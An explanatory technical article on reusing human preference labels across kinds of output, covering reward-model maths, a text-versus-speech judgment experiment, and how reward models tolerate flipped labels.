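# Reward labels inherited from a different kind of output, and how far they transfer

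## What is an inherited reward label?

Companies that build generative models (systems that write text or make images, video and speech) usually finish training with a round of human judgment, in which people compare two outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to score any output. Developers then train the generative model, called the policy, to produce outputs that score well. Collecting human picks takes time and money, so developers often use judgments about one kind of output (the source output) to score another kind (the target output). An inherited label is a human judgment about a source output that a developer treats as a judgment about the target.

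### From a preference pair to a score

The label is derived from a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, the output that people preferred, $y_w$, and the output they rejected, $y_l$. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of such pairs. For each pair, three to five annotators compared two chatbot answers to the same prompt on a six-step scale, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. The researchers averaged the three ratings that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely.

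To turn picks into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of people preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The reward model is a neural network that outputs $r$, and training adjusts it to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, by minimizing the average over all pairs of

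$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the network scores the preferred answer two points higher than the rejected one, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the rejected answer two points higher, the pair adds 2.13 and produces a stronger correction.

The annotator's judgment enters this loss only as an ordering of two outputs. So a developer can replace two photographs with two videos, or two written answers with two recordings, keep the original ordering, and run the same calculation without an error message.

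### From a score to a trained policy

The policy then trains against the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, which is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

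$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula implies that with $\beta = 0.5$, one undeserved point makes an output about seven times as likely, relative to other outputs, as it was before training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same error makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

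Rafailov and colleagues explain that one purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. That reasoning fits their standard setup, in which the judged outputs came from the starting model. It fits inherited labels less well because, for example, the penalty keeps a video generator close to its own earlier videos, but a reward model that learned from photographs was trained on neither those videos nor the later ones.

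The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), that drops the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, that extra term cancels, and the policy can learn from the pairs directly by minimizing

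$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) cautions that DPO matches training with a reward model only under certain conditions. DPO can also use inherited labels. Rafailov and colleagues noted that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets, whose answers came from some other model. For that case, they advised first training the starting model on the preferred answers, to narrow the gap between it and the unknown model that wrote them.

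### A judgment of photographs in a video's reward

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained HPSv3, a reward model for still images, on 1.17 million comparisons between images for the same prompt. None of the comparisons involved video. Some of the choices came from users of the image generator Midjourney. For the rest, 9 to 19 annotators compared each pair on aesthetics, fit to the prompt and overall coherence. These annotators had first passed a test that checked their choices against those of professional artists.

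Two months later, the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) described two ways of using HPSv3 as part of the reward for a video generator. In the first, HPSv3 scores every frame of a generated video against the prompt "A high-quality image", and the average is the video's visual quality score. In the second, it scores the frames against the video's caption, and only the top 30% count, which reduces the effect of frames that no longer match the caption because the scene has changed. Either way, a video gets a higher reward if its frames resemble the photographs that people picked. When this was the only reward, the generated videos tended to have less motion, so the developers added a separate reward for motion.

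### Four ways of inheriting

LongCat-Video applied an existing reward model, unchanged, to a new kind of output. This form of inheritance takes the least work because it requires neither the old pairs nor further training of the reward model.

A developer can also keep the old pairs and train a new reward model on them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a small language model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a reward model trained this way. It reads two answers, writes out their strengths and weaknesses, then scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 to 6. Training penalizes the distance between these numbers and the values in the data. The design differs from Bradley–Terry, but it uses existing labels from the HelpSteer3 collection, from part of a public set of votes gathered on a chatbot-comparison site, and from a synthetic blend of safety examples. The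 answers in HelpSteer3 came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, including Gemma 2, Phi 3 and Mistral Large 2. Sixteen months later, the labels on those answers were helping to train a newer reasoning model.

With DPO, developers can reuse labels without training a reward model. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a small open model whose developers tried several public preference sets and chose UltraFeedback, a 2023 set judged by GPT-4 rather than by people. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reuses labels across several media at once. Its reward model learned from 248,000 general preference pairs, drawn largely from existing sets about text answers, answers to questions about images, and generated images, and from 69,000 newly collected pairs with written descriptions of the preference.

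Another way to inherit a label is to convert the judged outputs into a different form and copy the label across. For example, if someone prefers written answer A to written answer B, and a speech synthesizer reads both aloud, the recording of A is labelled as preferred. According to *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), this is currently the standard way to produce preference data for speech. Outputs can also be converted to text. *MSRL* (2026), which describes a reward model for images and video, replaces each picture or clip in a preference set with its caption, so that a judgment about something people saw becomes a judgment about two descriptions.

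Finally, a part can receive the label of the whole. A chatbot's answer consists of many tokens (word fragments), and a video generator starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many denoising steps. People and reward models usually judge only the finished output. *Video Generation Models*, a survey by Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that this single reward is commonly assigned to every step. A step that did nothing useful, or did damage that later steps repaired, then gets the same credit as the step that made the video good. To address this problem, the LongCat-Video developers changed their sampling so that videos for the same prompt start from the same noise and differ through randomness at a single step. A difference in reward can then be traced to that step.

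### Two sources of failure

An inherited label can mislead because people would judge the target output differently. For example, Broukhim and colleagues had one group read pairs of answers and another listen to the same words, and the two groups favoured the same answer for only 53 of 100 prompts. A reward model that reproduced the readers' choices perfectly would have picked the answer that listeners liked less on the other 47. The flip rate is the share of inherited labels that a fresh judgment of the target outputs would reverse. It needs a baseline because people also disagree about the same output. Broukhim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agreement between individual raters was 73–77% for text summaries and 63% for judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, so a second rater would reverse many labels even if the medium stayed the same.

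A reward model can also fail when its labels are sound, because its training data included nothing like the target outputs, a problem called distribution shift. Ma and colleagues consider earlier image scorers insufficient for evaluating newer generators because those scorers learned mostly from the pictures of one family of generators. This can happen even if people's taste in pictures hasn't changed. *OSP-Next* (2026), which describes a video generator, gives a similar reason for choosing a reward model trained on videos over ones trained on images, saying that it narrows the gap in evaluation. In robotics, where reward models judge whether a robot has done its task, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover. If those examples include robots dropping a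 cup but none putting it on the wrong shelf, the model may well count the wrong shelf as a success.

Fresh judgments of target outputs can show whether the fault lies in the inherited labels or in what the reward model has learned. The labels are at fault if new raters reverse them, and the model is at fault if the raters uphold the labels but it still ranks the outputs wrongly. Training on a wider range of source outputs may help the model rank unfamiliar ones. But where people judge the target by different standards, adding more source judgments doesn't help, because the model only learns the wrong standard more exactly.

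The four ways of inheriting labels carry different risks. An old verdict on two chatbot answers stays true of those answers, and problems arise only when the reward model scores newer ones. Converting outputs, or giving each part the label of the whole, can put false labels into the training data itself. Applying an image scorer to video carries both risks. Viewers care about movement, which photographs don't have, and frames from the middle of a motion may look unlike anything in the scorer's training set.

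### Why developers reuse labels anyway

Fresh labels are expensive. Wang and colleagues needed more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions to label the roughly 40,000 pairs in HelpSteer3, and they required relevant degrees for the science questions and software work experience for the code. Labels for newer media can cost even more. In the speech experiment, a listening trial took 136 seconds on average, compared with 79 for reading, and good reliability required about nine raters per pair. At the study's pay of $12 an hour, that is roughly $4 a pair, so labeling a speech collection as large as HelpSteer3 would cost over $160,000 in raters' wages alone. Converting the existing text to speech with a synthesizer and keeping its labels requires no new raters.

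For some kinds of output, there are also few labels to buy or reuse. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, screened about 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Li and colleagues say that reliable supervision for the temporal side of video is scarce and expensive, so developers fall back on proxies. In robotics, developers without a reusable judge have to write a reward by hand for every task, and Liang and colleagues count 114 methods that offer a reusable one instead.

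Partial reuse is common. For its voice model, *Step-Audio* (2025) reused human preferences among text models' answers, removed categories that are rare in spoken dialogue, such as code and mathematics, and added new ratings of responses to real audio prompts. Filtering by subject does not remove answers that read well but sound tedious.

Sets of labels tend to be reused for new models once they are public and licensed for commercial use. HelpSteer3's preference labels came out in March 2025 and were used to train a reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano that December. In March 2026 *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same preference data to train a reward model for another model. By October 2026 NVIDIA was using a training blend similar to that of the preceding Nemotron 3 Ultra, with newly collected preference data added (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

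## Do people judge the same content alike in text and in speech?

In the speech experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, readers and listeners preferred the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, about the rate expected by chance. But some of that disagreement comes from the noise in any small panel of raters, so the raw figure doesn't isolate the effect of switching from text to speech.

### The experiment

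The researchers took 100 exchanges, each with two competing answers, from PRISM, a public collection of chats in which people from 75 countries rated replies from 21 language models. They drew a quarter of the exchanges from the 10% of the collection where the answers differed most in length, to ensure that some pairs had a long answer and a short one. A speech synthesizer read all 200 answers aloud in the same neutral voice, and the researchers replaced any recordings that had audible faults.

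Forty-eight people read the answers and 46 others listened to them. Both groups saw the earlier conversation as text, then read or heard the two answers one after the other. They scored each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider without numbers, then chose the better one or declared a tie. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before they could replay or skip it. Each answer received eight to ten ratings from each group, and the answer with the higher average counted as that group's winner.

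Listeners were at least as consistent with one another as readers were. The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers rather than from the raters or chance. It was only 0.31 in audio and 0.24 in text for a single rater, but 0.81 in audio and 0.74 in text for the average of about nine raters. So the low agreement between the groups doesn't mean that speech is too hard to judge.

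### How much disagreement could rater noise cause?

With only 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement runs from about 43% to 63%. To interpret this, suppose that readers and listeners had identical underlying preferences and differed only through noise. The correlation between their average ratings would then be

$$\rho = \sqrt{R_{\text{text}}\,R_{\text{audio}}} = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} \approx 0.77$$

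where $R$ is the reliability of each group's average. Kaschel and Hildebrandt (2023), in *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, used the same correction for ratings of faces. If answer A's lead over answer B follows a bivariate normal distribution across the two groups (a bell curve in two variables) with this correlation, both groups pick the same winner with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \approx 78\%$$

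By this benchmark, noise would explain 22 disagreements in 100, and the observed 47 would be far too many.

But 78% is probably too high a benchmark. The reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.81 describe ratings of single answers, while the winner depends on the difference between two ratings. Raters may agree that both answers to one prompt are good and both answers to another are poor. That agreement raises the reliability of single ratings, but subtracting one rating from the other removes it and leaves the noise from both. If the average ratings of the two answers to a prompt had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the reliability of the differences would be only 0.48 in text and 0.62 in audio, and expected agreement would drop from 78% to 68%.

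Broukhim and colleagues also measured this more directly for 30 of the prompts. They repeatedly split each group into random halves and counted how often the halves chose the same winner. The halves agreed on 54% of prompts among readers and 56% among listeners. Adjusting for the extra noise in half-panels with the Spearman–Brown formula gives reliabilities for the differences of about 0.24 in text and 0.33 in audio, and an expected agreement of 59% between full panels with identical preferences. These 30 prompts were harder than most, since even the average ratings had reliabilities of only 0.45 in text and 0.66 in audio. The right benchmark for all 100 prompts is therefore probably between 59% and 78%. The observed 53% is clearly below 78% but within sampling error of 59%.

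Counting winners is thus a weak test, and the sizes of the ratings contain more information. Across the 30 prompts, A's lead over B differed between readers and listeners by a median of 13 points. Given the rating noise, identical preferences would have produced a median of about 9, so the medium does seem to have changed people's judgments. The researchers found no overall lean, but their statistical model fitted the data substantially better when the effect of the medium could vary from prompt to prompt, with swings of nearly half a standard deviation in either direction. A developer can't repair such labels by adding a constant, because the correction would have to be positive for some prompts and negative for others.

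After removing the noise from the 47%, the estimated share of preferences that the medium itself reverses is about 46% using the 78% benchmark and 39% using the 59% benchmark. These estimates are very uncertain, and with the lower benchmark the interval includes zero. If the true figure is near 40%, a reward model would need far more data to learn from such labels.

Readers and listeners agreed more often when the researchers counted only pairs with clear preferences, meaning wide rating gaps in both text and speech. They agreed least on the 40 prompts that make sense only with the preceding turn of the conversation. The winner changed between text and speech 68% of the time on these prompts, compared with 35% on self-contained prompts. Noise alone would change the winner at most 50% of the time on average, so readers and listeners may have opposite preferences on these prompts. However,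 with only 40 prompts, the 68% rate is just beyond what chance would produce.

### What listeners weigh differently

The three prompts with the largest shifts show that people can prefer an answer in text but not in speech, or the reverse, even when the words are the same. The last two columns give the average ratings of answers A and B.

| Request | How the answers differ | Readers (A, B) | Listeners (A, B) |
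|---|---|---|---|
| An interesting fact about fish | A gives three facts, B gives one | 82, 48 | 58, 91 |
| A six-month wrestling storyline | B tells a richer story but breaks off early | 73, 45 | 73, 90 |
| Something lighter to watch | B continues into an invented dialogue | 66, 68 | 75, 34 |

Readers praised the extra fish facts, while a listener complained that the answer "went off course". In the wrestling example, people can see at a glance that a written plan stops three months early, but they may not notice after more than a minute of narration. In the last example, readers could skip the stray dialogue, but listeners had to hear it. Picking the most extreme cases out of 100 exaggerates the effect, but the shift in the fish example is about five times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance.

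The raters' written reasons also differed. Listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, while readers used "detail" and "response" more often. Longer answers earned higher ratings in both text and audio, but the increase was about 40% larger in text. The evidence for that difference is thin (p = 0.045).

Listeners also picked winners on smaller rating differences. When readers named a winner, they had rated the two answers 41.7 points apart on average, compared with 27.9 points for listeners. If developers converting ratings into labels treat any gap under 30 points as a tie because that works for text, they will discard many of the listeners' real preferences.

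### Changing the voice and the context

A flat synthetic voice might make all answers seem alike, which would explain the smaller gaps. To test this, the researchers had new listeners judge answers to 30 of the prompts in three other voices. With two of them, the gaps stayed about as narrow as before, at 28 and 26 points, against 41 for text. The third and most expressive voice widened the gap to 37 points, closing about 61% of the distance to text. That voice also spoke faster and came from a different synthesizer, so its expressiveness may not be the cause. Its difference from the original voice was also not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

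In another test, listeners heard the earlier conversation instead of reading it. When one voice spoke both parts, the average gap was 16.5 points, compared with 19 in the original audio setup and 32 for text on the same prompts. Giving the user and the assistant different voices raised it to 29. The one-voice result is uncertain because 10 of the 22 raters in that group barely distinguished between answers. Among the slower half of the group, who seem to have paid more attention, the gap was close to the original setup's.

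These tests suggest that part of the narrowing comes from monotonous sound and the rest from listening itself. They are much weaker evidence about whether the winning answer changes, because 30 prompts are too few to measure that.

All the raters lived in the United States, and most were native English speakers. The answers came from chatbots that wrote for a screen, and the researchers removed offensive material. The experiment is therefore a good test of the common practice of reading existing text answers aloud, at least for everyday conversation. It doesn't measure how often preferences would change for answers composed for speech, for natural voices with hesitation and emotion, for refusals of harmful requests, or for listeners outside the United States. Readers also saw the answers one at a time, to match the audio, whereas text annotators often see them side by side. The difference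 between ordinary text labels and listeners' judgments could therefore be larger or smaller than the experiment found.

### Other content judged in two forms

In an earlier experiment, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024, *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*) had people rate the same 80 GPT-4 answers as text or as audio, on scales from 0 to 2. Helpfulness scored 1.95 in both forms, though this was so near the top of the scale that the test could easily have missed a change. Relevance and correctness barely changed. The score for suitable length fell from 1.70 in text to 1.44 in audio, and the scores for amount of information and ease of understanding also fell. About 90% of the low marks for length were complaints that the answer was too long. Participants rated each answer on its own, so the results don't show how often the preferred answer in a pair would change. A penalty applied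 equally to every answer would change no preferences, but one that falls mainly on long answers can lead people to prefer a short answer over a long one that they would have preferred in text.

*Beyond Transcripts*, a 2026 comparison of ten ways to collect human summaries, also found that people wrote shorter and less informative summaries from audio than from transcripts. The difference disappeared when several people edited one another's summaries while listening, so some of it may reflect the effort of listening once. This evidence is indirect, because writing a summary is a different task from choosing between two summaries. Direct evidence is scarce, partly because most human evaluations of speech summaries use only the transcript, according to *Summarizing Speech* (2025).

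Code can likewise be judged by reading it or by running it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,731 votes from people who could run two AI-written programs before choosing between them. The study had no comparison group that only read the code, but it tested how well 15 AI models predicted the votes with and without the results of running the programs. Thirteen did better with the results. The best of them went from 58.7% to 66.2% correct, with ties as a third option, while one model dropped from 57.3% to 46.8%. The benefit was greatest for diagrams, which are hard to picture from source code.

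The form of the evidence matters more for some qualities than for others. *Cookie-Bench* (2026) compares automated judges of web pages with human judgments. For simulations, a judge that had the code and one screenshot but no video agreed with people 73.4% of the time on looks but only 46.7% on whether the page worked. In *WebVR* (2026), AI judges overall matched design experts' preferences almost as often from code alone (76.7%) as from video alone (79.3%), and did best with both. However, a judge that saw only code could give a high score to a page that came up blank. Both papers tested AI judges, so their results indicate what information each form contains but don't measure how people's own preferences would change.

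Judgments of faces transfer much better between video and still images. Rhodes, Lie and colleagues (2011), in *Facial Attractiveness Ratings from Video-Clips and Static Images Tell the Same Story*, filmed 60 men for ten seconds each and took one still from each clip. Separate groups of 13 women rated the silent clips and the stills. The average ratings correlated at 0.83, with a reliability of 0.92 in each form. By the formula used above for speech, the two groups would pick the same face from a random pair about 81% of the time, and noise in the ratings would limit agreement to 87% even if people judged clips and stills alike. The researchers had chosen frames with a neutral expression and a closed mouth, which avoids the odd faces people make in mid-movement.

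Across 14 studies, Kaschel and Hildebrandt found an average correlation of 0.70 between ratings of photographs and ratings of the same people on video or in person. They had expected about 0.6 after allowing for noise. But correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.81 within a single study, so the average may not hold for a particular set of photographs.

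## How much label error can a reward model absorb?

With enough data, a reward model can learn the right ranking even if almost half of its labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random and so cancel out. Systematic errors depend on features of the outputs, so they don't cancel. Most of the theory deals with random errors, but inherited labels tend to have systematic ones.

### Random flips

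Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed a model of error in which chance reverses each label independently of what the example contains. In its simplest version, every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of flipping. Suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer output A to output B. A recorded label favours A if the rater preferred A and the label survived, or if the rater preferred B and the label flipped. The share of labels favouring A is therefore

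$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon$$

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If 80% of people prefer A and a quarter of the labels flip, 65% of the labels still favour A. For any flip rate $\varepsilon$ below one half, the margin shrinks but the majority preference stays the same. At one half, every pair looks like a tie, and above one half the ranking reverses.

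A smaller majority takes more data to detect. With $n$ labels on a pair, chance moves the observed share by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. When flips multiply the majority by $1-2\varepsilon$, the developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to detect it as reliably. The last column applies this to a collection of 40,000 pairs, about the size of HelpSteer3.

| Labels flipped | Majority multiplied by | Data needed | Clean pairs worth as much as 40,000 flipped ones |
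|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 times | 25,600 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 4 times | 10,000 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times | 1,600 |
| 47% | 0.06 | 278 times | 144 |

The 47% row corresponds to the raw disagreement between readers and listeners in the speech experiment. The estimates with rater noise removed, 39% and 46%, would require about 21 and 156 times the data.

This factor also appears in formal results. For example, *Learning from Data with Heterogeneous Noise using SGD* (2014) bounds the average squared size of a training step at $3 + 1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ for a linear classifier with a correction for flips. But the factor is only a rough guide, and it is too low for pairs on which people largely agree. If 90% prefer A, flipping a quarter of the labels raises the data needed about ninefold, because the flips also make the labels more variable.

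If inherited errors were random, reusing labels would usually save money. With 40% of labels flipped at random, an inherited label would carry about 4% as much information as a fresh one. A fresh comparison of two recordings costs $4 by the earlier estimate, so an inherited label would be worth using if converting the pair to speech cost less than about 16 cents.

Flips also distort the scores. If 25% of labels are flipped, a true lead of two points looks like 0.80 and a true lead of four points looks like 1.05. Suppose A truly leads B by two points and B truly leads C by two. Bradley–Terry scores can't match the labels, because two leads of 0.80 would put A ahead of C by 1.60, not 1.05. The fitted scores still rank the outputs correctly if raters compare every pair equally often, because the order then depends only on each output's number of wins. The ranking may be wrong if raters compare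 some pairs more often than others, or if the model is too simple. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a 2008 proof by Long and Servedio that, even with uniform flips, linear models trained with a common family of losses can do little better than random guessing.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models of two sizes on about 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. In the smaller model, with 86 million parameters, reversing 10% of the labels lowered preference accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% reversed. But the average lead it gave preferred answers halved with about 16% reversed. In the larger model, with 2 billion parameters, the lead halved at about 33%. These results are roughly in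 line with the formula above, which predicts halving at 25% for close pairs and at about 20% for pairs with a true lead of two points.

Preference accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual judgments change. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model chose differently on 11% of the test pairs than it did when trained on the original labels. Accuracy barely moved, so many of these changes must have offset one another.

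Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, selecting them by the score gap between the two outputs in each pair. Reversing the pairs with the widest gaps left the signal largely intact, but reversing those with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the smaller model changed its choice on 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as when Wu reversed half of all labels at random (44%). This counts against inherited labels, because readers and listeners disagreed most when preferences were weak.

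Errors on close pairs aren't always so harmful. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and sampled 300,000 labels from it with Bradley–Terry probabilities. As a result, 33.6% of the labels contradicted the model's ranking, mostly on close pairs. Smaller reward models trained on these labels still improved with more data much as those trained on error-free labels did, although the researchers suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend becomes clear.

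The difference is that Bradley–Terry noise never makes the worse answer the likely winner. Wu's targeted reversals did so for every pair they touched. If each pair $x$ has its own flip probability $\varepsilon(x)$, the earlier formula becomes

$$\tilde p(x) - \tfrac12 = \big(1-2\varepsilon(x)\big)\left(p(x)-\tfrac12\right)$$

A sufficiently flexible model with enough data can recover the order of every pair for which $\varepsilon(x)$ is below one half. Where it is above one half, more data makes the model more likely to learn the wrong order. You can't tell from the average flip rate how many pairs are above one half. In the speech experiment, for example, reversals were much more common on prompts that depended on the previous turn.

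Aouad and colleagues also found that the best average quality they could reach by selecting answers with the reward model grew slowly with extra data, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 40,000 to 160,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 6%. So if a quarter of the labels flip at random, the fourfold loss of information may lower that quality only slightly.

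### Correcting the loss

If the flip rate is known, a developer can remove the average effect of the flips. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does this for direct preference optimization, using a method that Natarajan and colleagues had developed for ordinary classification. Let $z$ be the lead that the model gives to the recorded winner and $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ the usual loss. The method combines the losses for the recorded order and the opposite order, as $a\,\ell(z) + b\,\ell(-z)$, with $a$ and $b$ chosen so that the flips cancel on average.

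Write $z^*$ for the lead of the true winner. The recorded label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the average of the combined loss is

$$\big[a(1-\varepsilon)+b\varepsilon\big]\,\ell(z^*) + \big[a\varepsilon+b(1-\varepsilon)\big]\,\ell(-z^*)$$

For this to equal the clean loss $\ell(z^*)$, the first bracket must be one and the second zero. Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives the robust DPO loss:

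$$\hat\ell(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With 25% flips, the multipliers are 1.5 and −0.5. For a true lead of two points, the corrected loss is −0.87 if the label is right and 3.13 if it is wrong. Labels are right three quarters of the time, so the average is 0.13, the same as the loss for a clean label. At 47% flips the multipliers grow to 8.8 and −7.8, so individual labels push the model strongly in both directions and it takes many of them to average out.

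Since $\ell(-z) = \ell(z) + z$, the corrected loss can also be written as

$$\hat\ell(z) = \ell(z) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z$$

In other words, the correction adds a constant push towards the recorded winner, which makes up for the way random flips shrink the leads.

The guarantee requires labels to be flipped independently, at the same known rate $\varepsilon$ for every pair, though in practice the researchers suggest tuning the rate on held-out data. Their bound on the policy's performance also requires the starting model's outputs to have good coverage. Under these conditions, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO with clean labels. In a test on writing positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, robust DPO achieved an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels, while uncorrected DPO achieved 0.88. Applying the same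 correction to a separate reward model raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid the need to know the flip rate. They use losses for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is always the same constant $K$. The average loss under random flips is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\big(K-\ell(z)\big) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

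If a loss is symmetric, meaning its values at $z$ and $-z$ sum to a constant, uniform label flips only rescale the expected loss and add a constant, so the best model stays the same for any flip rate below one half. One example is the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^z)$, which never exceeds one. The usual logistic loss isn't symmetric and keeps growing as the model becomes more confident that a label is wrong, so it pushes the model harder to fit bad labels. *Label Noise* (2024) describes the same property, which it calls "immunity", for a count of mistakes. With uniform flips, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy labels also makes the fewest on the clean ones.

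The drawback of symmetric losses is that they recover the order of the outputs but not the size of the gaps between them. The correct order guarantees that the best policy under the KL penalty improves on the starting model. But the size of the gaps determines how far that policy moves, so the improvement may be smaller than it would be with accurate scores.

In an artificial task that paired handwritten digits and treated the larger as better, flipping 40% of the labels reduced accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3% with the logistic loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. Nishimori and colleagues then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on two public preference sets. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred its answers to reference answers.

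| Loss | Anthropic's set, no added flips | Anthropic's set, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO here, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. A loss that is correct on average can still perform poorly in a single training run, particularly at 40% flips, where the multipliers are 3 and −2. The sigmoid loss did better, but it was already ahead without added flips, so only part of its advantage at 40% comes from tolerating flipped labels.

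Nishimori and colleagues also allow one-sided error, in which labels favouring the first answer flip at a different rate from labels favouring the second. They show that this is equivalent to a single average rate, because the order of the answers is arbitrary. But both rates must be below one half, which rules out one of their own examples, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to an older model's. A symmetric loss can't correct this annotator's errors, which occur in every pair where GPT-4 gave the worse answer.

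### When a model surpasses its labels

A model can avoid reproducing some label errors even without a corrected loss. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) showed that GPT-4, the student, often outperformed the much weaker teacher model whose labels it was trained on. This resembles inheritance because the student learns from labels known to be imperfect, but it differs from random flipping because a teacher that mislabels an example will usually do so every time.

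*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two benefits of training a student model on a teacher model's labels. In pseudolabel correction, the student gets some examples right that the teacher got wrong. In coverage expansion, it does well on examples that the teacher never labelled. Both depend on neighbours, which are similar examples, such as paraphrases of a sentence. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student tends to treat neighbours alike, it can't copy the mistake without getting the neighbours wrong too.

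For a class of examples on which the teacher's error rate is $\alpha$, their bound for pseudolabel correction is

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{true}} \le \mathrm{err}_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac32 c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,u$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_{\text{true}}$ is how often the student is wrong, $\mathrm{err}_{\text{teacher}}$ is how often it disagrees with the teacher, and $u$ is the share of examples that the student doesn't treat like their neighbours. $c$ measures how well the correctly labelled examples are connected to the mislabelled ones. If $c$ is 0.8, any sizeable share of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among at least 0.8 times that share of the mislabelled ones. This condition applies only to sets of examples that the student's choices could produce. When $c$ is above two thirds, the middle term becomes negative and the bound can fall below the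 teacher's error rate.

The researchers tested this on film reviews with a crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and left the rest unlabelled. On negative reviews, where $c$ was about 0.85, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five runs. On positive reviews, $c$ was only about 0.50, and the student's worst error rate was 35%, slightly above the teacher's 33%. On unlabelled reviews, the student's worst error rates were 16% and 29%, much better than guessing. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and attributes the gain to examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a harder one, which the student can learn from the same label.

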